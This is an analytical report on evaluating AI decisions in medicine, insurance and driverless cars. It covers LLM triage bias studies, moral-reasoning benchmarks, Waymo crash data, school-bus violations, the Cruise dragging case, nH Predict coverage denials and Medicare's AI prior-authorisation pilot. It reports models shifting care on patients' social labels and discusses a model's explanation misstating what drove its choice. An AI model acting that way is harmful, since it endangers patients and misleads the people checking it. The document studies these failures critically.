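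Social labels made more difference in a larger study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in 2025. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* says the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed details such as race, gender, sexuality, income or housing while keeping the symptoms the same. Each case had 32 versions, and the models made 1.7 million recommendations. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, the models sometimes changed the patient's priority, tests or treatment for reasons unrelated to the illness. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the symptoms warranted.

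Race and insurance may have mattered so little in the first study because choosing between two patients leaves less room for a label to affect the answer than writing an open list of tests and treatments, as in the second. An assessor should therefore test the task that the hospital will give the model. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested combinations of sex and race for bias that separate checks on each could miss. They also found that language models performed better than conventional predictors when data were missing or came from a different population, so a biased language model may still have advantages over the software it would replace.

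### A diagnosis that hides the urgency

Even differences between patients that have a medical basis can mislead a model. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea, and changed only the age and gender. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table shows how often the models sent young patients to an emergency department.

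| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a tumour or other growth as a possible cause. They rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes, at 7 to 9 out of 10, but recommended an ordinary appointment for the women. The difference between the sexes disappeared for patients aged 65.

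Using gender to estimate the most likely diagnosis is reasonable. The mistake is letting that diagnosis determine the urgency, which depends on how likely and how harmful the dangerous conditions are. Suppose a hospital wants anyone with at least a 5 per cent chance of a growth in the skull to come in at once, and the chance is 30 per cent for the man and 10 per cent for the woman. Both should come in at once, even if their most likely diagnoses differ. Wong therefore recommends that developers separate the estimate of urgency from the diagnosis. The study used a single set of symptoms, so it shows that this mistake occurs but not how common it is.

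A test that required identical answers for men and women would be too strict, because some symptoms carry different risks for each. The assessor therefore has to decide beforehand which details ought to change the answer. The UT Southwestern researchers could partly avoid that decision by using what later happened to each patient, but nobody can use later records to determine which of two equally suitable patients should have received a kidney.

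### What agreement with people proves

For dilemmas without a known answer, researchers usually measure agreement with people. High agreement shows that a model can predict what a group would say, which helps in finding out whether its choices would surprise the public, but it is poor evidence that the choices are good. For example, Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare executives over homeless people. A model that ignores social status has a larger *D* than an otherwise identical one that shares this preference, so under Takemoto's measure, removing the bias would count as a loss of alignment. Takemoto defines alignment as closeness to these respondents, who came mostly from Western countries, and not to any universal standard.

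Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, separate two abilities that such tests often confuse. One is to predict, for a question *q* and a population *π*, the probability

P(*j* | *q*, *π*)

that someone will give the judgment *j*. The other is to take a moral theory *T*, find the features of the case that matter under it, and derive a judgment with a valid justification. A model can have either ability without the other. It might match the public's answers on kidneys with no grasp of any principle, as the decision tree did. It might also apply a principle perfectly and disagree with most people because most people reject the principle.

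Researchers could also aim to match the choices of one trusted person instead of an average. In 2022 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to explore this for battlefield and mass-casualty triage, where experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first. The programme's researchers measure the attributes that guide a chosen decision-maker and build software that can make choices based on those attributes. They then test whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to software that closely matches the decision-maker.

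This approach at least makes the choice of values explicit, since someone has to name the person whom the software should follow. But the persona study suggests that a model told to act like a certain kind of medic may act out a stereotype. Dickerson and colleagues also found that models could not recover a person's preferences from a few examples of that person's earlier kidney decisions. Even a close match would reproduce the medic's faults along with the medic's judgement, including any tendency to make frequent visitors wait.

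### Grading the reasons

If good people can reach different conclusions, it may be fairer to grade how a model reasons than what it decides. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, assembled 1,000 moral dilemmas, some from healthcare, and had 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy write lists of what good reasoning about each should include or avoid. There are 23,018 criteria in all. Each has a weight from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for something essential. A model satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding the fault. Its score is in effect

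sum of |weight| over satisfied criteria / sum of |weight| over all criteria.

A model's reasoning about which of two patients should receive a liver might be scored on four criteria. It should compare their urgency (+3), consider how long each would live with the liver (+2) and mention waiting time (+1), and it should not assume that a heavy drinker deserves less care (−3). A model that only compares urgency and avoids the assumption earns 3 points for each, or 6 out of 9 (67 per cent), whichever patient it chooses. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

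The researchers graded the reasoning that 14 model configurations wrote before their final answers. On average, the models met 81.1 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 per cent of those for weighing considerations. (The second figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives 41.5.) Scores had almost no correlation with results in mathematics or programming. Unlike in Takemoto's driving test, larger models did not reliably do better, perhaps because small models write out more of their steps.

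Comparisons between companies are less reliable. For several commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, so a low score may mean the summary left something out. Another language model did the grading, and its grades matched those of human graders well but far from perfectly.

Longer reasoning also meets more criteria because it mentions more things, so a model can gain credit by listing considerations that it never uses. To correct for length, Chiu and colleagues also publish a score that multiplies the original by 1,000 and divides it by the reasoning's average length in characters. Kierans and colleagues object that this rewards models for showing less of their reasoning. The formula can do this, since a model that satisfies 60 per cent of the criteria in 2,000 characters gets a corrected score of 30, while one that satisfies 20 per cent in 500 characters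 gets 40.

More broadly, Kierans and colleagues complain that no existing benchmark gives researchers a shared, precise account of what each moral theory requires, so graders can't tell whether a model has misunderstood a principle or misapplied it. MoReBench partly addresses this with 150 cases in which models must reason within a named theory. Models averaged 65.9 per cent for Kant's ethics, 64.8 per cent for utilitarianism and 58.0 per cent for Aristotle's virtue ethics. Kierans and colleagues want experts to build much larger sets of worked examples, and researchers to grade a model's reasoning separately from its verdict.

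It could be easier to start testing with organ allocation and triage than with moral philosophy, because these services already have written rules. Suppose a policy ranks patients by urgency, breaks ties by waiting time and forbids any use of age. An assessor can give a model this policy and two equally urgent patients. Swapping their waiting times should reverse the model's answer, and swapping only their ages should not change it. If the model passes both tests but its explanation cites the younger patient's longer life expectancy, that reason did not determine the choice. If the explanation cites waiting time but the answer changes when only the ages are swapped, the explanation is false in a way that could harm a patient.

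## Monitoring driverless cars in traffic

Once driverless cars carry passengers, an assessor can count the people they injure instead of estimating the number from tests. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to turn that count into a rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety website, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent rarer, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

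### Who gains and who bears the remainder

As Hölzer warned, an overall safety figure can improve while danger shifts from people inside vehicles to people outside them. Waymo breaks down its injury crashes by type, so readers can check for this shift.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change | Share of human total | Share of Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
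| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% | 5% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% | 4% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Other | 250 | 56 | −78% | 24% | 31% |
| All | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | 100% | 100% |

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are involved in 13 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes. The figure for the human drivers would be about 20 per cent, so Waymo's cars do not seem to have become safer at the expense of people outside them. However, these categories do not separate children from adults, and the pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children far more often than adults.

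Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, and they now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Usually another driver hits the Waymo car from behind. In an earlier set of records, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from behind and only 2 in which it hit the vehicle in front. People in cars, including the drivers behind, therefore suffer most of the remaining harm.

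### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that the regulator NHTSA requires from operators of automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human count accordingly. Because crash rates vary a lot within a city, it also adjusts the human figures to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

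Without the first adjustment, the human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

Both rates count crashed vehicles, which is fairer than counting crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same rate as each driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if the assessor compared it with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles.

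Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower than the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 99. Rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower. None of the eleven crash types had a significantly higher rate, although a real increase in a rare type could easily go unnoticed at that mileage.

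Teoh and colleagues did a more independent analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, though they too had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Operators must report scrapes that most people would ignore, so the researchers read the written account of each incident and counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

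The two analyses use very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area and Waymo favours the busy districts its cars serve. Compared with their own benchmarks, Waymo still finds 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city, and Teoh and colleagues find 76 per cent fewer. An assessor can therefore be confident that the cars injure fewer people, but much less confident about the exact percentage.

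The independent evidence on cyclists is weak. Three of the 64 crashes involved a cyclist, and human drivers would have had about 2.5 such crashes over the same distance. With numbers this small, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's newer count of 9 injury crashes, against 65 for human drivers, is much better evidence, but nobody outside the company has yet repeated that comparison.

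Empty seats explain part of the fall in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty because they were driving between passengers. Avoiding injuries this way is a real benefit, but it does not show that the software drives well. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer to the suspicion that empty seats explain most of the fall in injuries.

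### Deaths and new software

None of the driverless cars that Teoh and colleagues studied was in a fatal crash. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33), so the absence of fatal crashes is weak evidence that driverless cars have a lower rate than human drivers.

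At the same human rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, explaining that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious injuries or worse includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, although missing police reports could hide others. If all three were fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have that few fatal crashes or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. If none was fatal, the chance of such a fleet having the same record would be only about 1 in 400. Publishing the number of deaths would therefore be useful even before the company can calculate a reliable rate.

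As in test driving, adding up years of miles mixes different versions of the software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, warns insurers that each release may change the risk overnight. Suppose a faulty release doubled Waymo's injury rate for a month while the fleet drove 17 million miles. There would be about 11 more injury crashes, but the headline reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. To catch a bad release, an assessor has to look at recent miles separately, even though the numbers will be noisier.

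### The mix of crashes

Other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the types of crashes rather than how often they happen. It compares 828 crashes of cars with automated driving systems (ADS) between 2021 and 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes from the same years, using a language model to sort the written accounts by type.

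Under every definition of a reportable crash, two types of crash made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the share was between 23 and 46 per cent of the human share, and for single-vehicle crashes it was between 19 and 56 per cent. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind.

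These figures describe the mix of crashes, not how often they happen. The rate of Waymo's rear-end injury crashes fell by 48 per cent, while their share of the total nearly tripled. An assessor who had only the shares might wrongly conclude that Waymo had made the road more dangerous for the drivers behind its cars. Automated cars could endanger those drivers, for example by braking abruptly to protect pedestrians, but Jang found no clear sign of this. Automated cars in rear-end crashes were standing still at impact slightly less often than human-driven ones.

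Jang's study also gives a reason for caution about crash reports, which the companies write themselves. In 26 cases, the points of contact on the vehicles showed that the automated car had hit the other one, but the language model reached that conclusion from the text in only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the points of contact to work out who hit whom. A regulator who relies on software to read company reports could easily adopt the companies' view of who was to blame.

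### Stopped school buses

Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that doesn't hurt anyone. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, Austin's school district documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo reported no collisions, so these incidents don't raise its injury rate.

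Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. NHTSA has not yet made a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

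The violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. Suppose the cars met 10,000 stopped buses before the fix and passed 20 of them, then met 60,000 afterwards and passed 30. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, yet the rate per bus would have fallen by 75 per cent. NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the fix to tell whether it was ineffective or had partly worked while the fleet grew.

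The defect could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The cars had evidently detected something, so the most likely fault is in the designers' rules about what a car must not do. A ban on passing has to hold until the bus switches off its lights, however long the car's passengers wait. Detection could still be at fault if the software lost track of the stop arm after first detecting it, as Uber's software in Tempe kept losing track of Elaine Herzberg's movement.

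### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The company stopped its driverless operations that month.

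The software failed to detect the person under the car. Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, since a car stopped in the road is a danger. The rule caused harm here only because the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have known not to move the car.

A crash count can miss the worst part of this case, which is that the car dragged the pedestrian after the first impact. NHTSA's data on automated cars record only the most severe injury in each crash, and Waymo's comparison uses the same measure. If the first impact had already injured her seriously, the dragging would leave the count unchanged, however much worse it made her injuries. To find that harm, an assessor has to read the account of what the car did after the impact.

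### A child near a school in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

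The claim is plausible as far as it goes. Software can react faster than a person, and the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so hitting the child at 6 miles per hour involves less than a fifth of the energy of hitting the child at 14. But the model driver starts at the same speed as the car. For a vehicle that brakes at a steady rate *b* over a distance *d*,

*u*² = *v*² − 2*bd*,

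where *v* is the speed at the start and *u* the speed at the end. Slowing from 17 to 6 means that 2*bd* was about 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that was travelling at √253, or 15.9 miles per hour. In other words, on these rough figures the car would not have reached the child at all if it had been going about 1 mile per hour slower. Even the slower-reacting model driver could have stopped from 10.

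The comparison therefore leaves out the most important decision, which was how fast to drive past double-parked cars outside a school. The car's sensors could not detect anything through the SUV, so detection is not obviously at fault. If the software failed, it failed at prediction. It should have allowed for a hidden child and slowed down more, though the designers would also have had to value that caution above a few seconds of the passenger's time.

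### A closed freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and pointed to similar incidents in May. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had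 made the company halt freeway rides in California.

The cars seem to have failed to detect the closure, since they treated a closed road as open. With the patrol cars, the fault was probably in prediction, because the car behaved as if they were slow traffic it could overtake, when they were deliberately holding everyone back. It is also worrying that three cars entered the same closure. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, we learn little about what the next driver will do, but cars that share software are likely to share the mistake, so road workers may face it repeatedly.

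Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. The 82 per cent reduction therefore provides no evidence about freeways, where these incidents happened.

### Whether fewer injuries are enough

The argument for deploying driverless cars starts with Waymo's cars having had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. Waymo cites RAND research which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than holding them back for years to improve them. Jonathan Adkins, head of the state highway safety association GHSA, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" in which thousands die.

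The size of the benefit depends on which trips the cars replace. A Waymo car could drive more than five miles for every mile a human driver would have driven and still be in fewer injury crashes. But a robotaxi trip that nobody would otherwise have made by car adds some risk without replacing any human driving. Teoh and colleagues warn that such trips could reduce or even reverse the benefit.

One objection is that some of the people injured in Waymo's 183 crashes would have been safe if a person had been driving. Telling one of them that 841 other crashes did not happen does little to justify the injury. A better reply is that their own risk had also gone down, before anyone knew who would be hurt. That is true for pedestrians and probably for cyclists. The reply is not yet available for children getting off school buses or workers on a closed freeway, because Waymo's figures contain no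 comparison for them. If their risk has gone up, they are bearing more danger so that others can be safer, and fewer crashes overall does not explain why they should.

Waymo's overall record does not justify repeated lawbreaking that the company could prevent while keeping nearly all of the benefit. The injury figures compare its fleet with human drivers, but a regulator has other options, such as keeping the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until they reliably stop for school buses.

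By Waymo's figures, restricting its cars leads to about three more injury crashes for every million miles of city driving that go back to human drivers. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Someone who treats the law as one consideration among others would want to know whether the cars or human drivers do this more often per bus, and would let the cars continue if they did better and the restriction caused more injuries than it prevented. Someone who treats the law as a constraint would not accept that trade-off, and would point out that a company can correct a whole fleet in a way that nobody can correct a whole population of drivers. The second view seems stronger when a known fault has persisted after one attempt to fix it. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, also caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet safe.

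California's freeway order takes roughly this approach. It barred the cars from freeways, where they had repeatedly entered work zones and no human benchmark exists, but let them keep running on city streets, where the evidence of benefit is strong. The order will remain in force until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the faults.

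## Monitoring triage and coverage algorithms in use

Hospitals and insurers have weaker evidence about their software than Waymo has about its cars. Crashes are immediate and usually reported, so Waymo can count its own and compare them with those of human drivers. If a triage program gives a patient low priority and the patient goes home, a missed illness may come to light months later in another hospital's records. If an insurer refuses to pay for an operation and the patient goes without it, nobody can observe how that patient would have fared with it. Staff can also overrule the software, so a good result may be due to the program, to a nurse who ignored it, or to both.

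### Triage software in three emergency departments

A 2025 study in NEJM AI by Andrew Taylor and colleagues examined triage software in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System. It covered 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department adopted the software. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 analysis of the same hospitals' finances, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe the software as a trained predictor that uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival. It estimates how likely the patient is to need emergency surgery, to need a hospital bed, and either to need intensive care or to die in hospital.

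If the risk of surgery, intensive care or death passes a threshold, the software recommends urgency level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the chance of needing a hospital bed determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and then chooses the level.

| Level the nurse chose | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
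| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

The number of urgent ratings hardly changed, although the departments handled about 9 per cent more visits. According to a news account of the study, Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses also got better at spotting patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. Lowering the threshold for an urgent rating finds more of these patients only by rating more patients urgent. If nurses found more of them while rating a smaller share of patients urgent, they were ranking patients better.

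The median time in the department fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those minutes to the software after adjusting for other differences. Critically ill patients benefited the most and reached critical care over two hours sooner.

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. Nurses who usually agreed did better overall than the software alone, and those who rarely agreed did worse. Following the advice may have helped, or, as Taylor and colleagues point out, the first group may have been better nurses who could tell when the advice was right.

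### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

This before-and-after study had no comparison group of departments working without the software over the same months. The two 180-day periods at each site also fell in roughly opposite halves of the year, so for a department that started in May, the study compared a winter with a summer. The three sites started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which makes it less likely that a single event, such as a wave of Covid, explains the results at all of them. But changes in staffing or in who came to the hospital could still account for part of the results.

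Using admission to intensive care as the measure of success also has a weakness, because staff partly decide who is admitted. If an urgent rating makes doctors watch a patient more closely and admit them sooner, the rating will look more accurate than it was. A trial of a different warning system, for patients already in hospital, suggests how large such an effect can be. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients monitored by the system were about 25 per cent more likely to go to intensive care but over 35 per cent less likely to die. That trial lasted a year, covered more than 60,000 patients and measured deaths, so it is much better evidence of benefit than faster triage is.

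Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. This is the most serious gap, because low-urgency ratings rose by more than 12,000 and chest pain became more common among the patients who received them. Most of these patients were probably fine, but if one in 1,000 had a heart attack at home, about 12 heart attacks would be missing from the results.

Levin and colleagues report that hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods, mainly because the departments could see more patients. A hospital that monitored only speed and revenue would count the software as a success even if patients with low-urgency ratings did worse. Danaher funded the financial analysis, and its subsidiary Radiometer sells the software. Two of the researchers work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties from the software.

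### Results by patient group and at other hospitals

*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, examines racial differences at these hospitals. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, detection of high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. If those second-hand figures are right, the software helped most in the group where nurses had been missing the most high-severity cases. The figures come from one health system, and the study's design has the same weaknesses as the main study's.

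*Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* evaluates a different hospital model, which warns staff when patients on general wards are getting worse. The paper reports similar sensitivity across social groups but lower specificity among the oldest patients, who therefore had more false alarms. The evaluation found no differences between groups in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Few comparisons of this kind have been published. In the October 2026 systematic review of AI triage, Ashour and colleagues describe the findings on equity as projections from assumptions, not observed outcomes.

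Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested whether software or triage nurses could better predict who would need a hospital bed. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports the results for 46,912 visits in late 2024. The software identified 70.8 per cent of the patients who went on to need a bed and the nurses identified 64.8 per cent. Combining the two did not improve on the software alone. A nurse's judgement may add more when judging who is in danger than when predicting who will need a bed, which is mainly useful for planning. That could explain the apparent conflict with the Yale result, where nurses who usually agreed with the software outperformed it.

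Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals* reports that another triage tool, KATE AI, is going into seven emergency departments in Massachusetts. TechTarget reports that leaders at a health system that adopted the tool assured nurses they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding it. Such a promise also makes monitoring easier, because a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the tool's advice is good if nurses fear blame for disagreeing.

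### A predicted stay as a limit on care

Insurers use predictions to decide how much care to pay for. A program called nH Predict estimates how many weeks an older patient may need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to the US insurer UnitedHealth since 2020. In 2023, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company. These plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older people.

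The court has not decided whether the families are right. US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the allegation that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of members' insurance agreements. The news organisation STAT had reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that the tool determines coverage. In Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson calls it a guide to the care a patient may need and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

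If the reported goal existed, its effect would have depended on how managers applied it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so staff would have had almost no room for judgement if the goal applied to each patient. If it applied to the average of many patients, they could have balanced long stays against short ones.

A predicted length of stay is a bad limit on coverage, even when the prediction is perfectly calibrated. If the software predicts the median stay for similar patients, half of them will need longer. An insurer that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut those patients' care short, and tests of the software's accuracy might not reveal the problem.

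Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested. Records of how often staff approved longer stays than the software predicted would be especially useful, because they would help show whether staff treated the software as a guide, as UnitedHealth describes it, or almost never went beyond its predictions.

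The case is still some way from trial. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for arguing whether the families may represent other members. By August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

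Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for treatment without requiring prior approval. On 1 January 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to review requests for 13 services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026) reports that the pilot covers six states, will run through 2031 and could affect nearly 6.5 million patients. Far fewer patients use these services in any one year, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* expected only a modest effect in the pilot's first year.

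The health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first measurement of the pilot's effect in JAMA in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results for the first six months. Compared with other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15 per cent and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general fall in medical care is unlikely to explain the result.

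The true effect on the patients covered may be larger because, as Levin-Scherz notes, the counts include people outside Medicare. If half of the procedures were for people in traditional Medicare and the other half did not change, an overall fall of 20 per cent would mean a 40 per cent fall among the people the pilot covers.

The study does not show whether those patients were better off. The missing procedures include some that reviewers refused, some still awaiting an answer and some that doctors stopped requesting. Some would have done no good and others would have relieved pain, but billing records do not measure pain.

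Government records show that the pilot started badly. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours but often did not, and one request was pending for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one refused more than it approved. The refusals may still have been right, since the agency picked these services because it thought doctors overused them. Doctors also reported patients crying in pain while they waited. Their accounts are credible, but nobody has checked how common such cases were.

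According to the records, the contractor for Ohio told the agency before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. That period could help researchers separate the effect of AI from that of paperwork. If the number of procedures in Ohio fell during it, the AI's judgements cannot have been the cause.

The contractors' pay is the most disputed part of the design. Contractors receive a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The agency says this gives them no incentive to deny requests, because it monitors denials and can cut contractors' payments or remove them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that a human clinician must also review every denial, and that the contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But EFF found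 that a low score for quality cuts payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

An invented example suggests that these safeguards are too weak. A contractor denies 1,000 requests of equal value, 770 rightly and 230 wrongly. Fifty patients appeal and 40 win, so the contractor is paid for 960 denials. A 10 per cent cut reduces its payment to the equivalent of 864. A contractor that denied only the 770 would have been paid for 770, so the careless one earns 12 per cent more. The threat of removal could still deter it, but only if the agency discovers the other 190 wrongful denials.

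Between January and March, the agency used some of its powers, questioning four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the services the agency might add later, and an 83-day wait for these would do far more harm than it does for most knee operations.

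### Routing patients through the NHS App

England's health service plans to use AI before a patient has spoken to anyone. A tool in the NHS App will ask about symptoms and direct people to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* says the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their GP in other ways.

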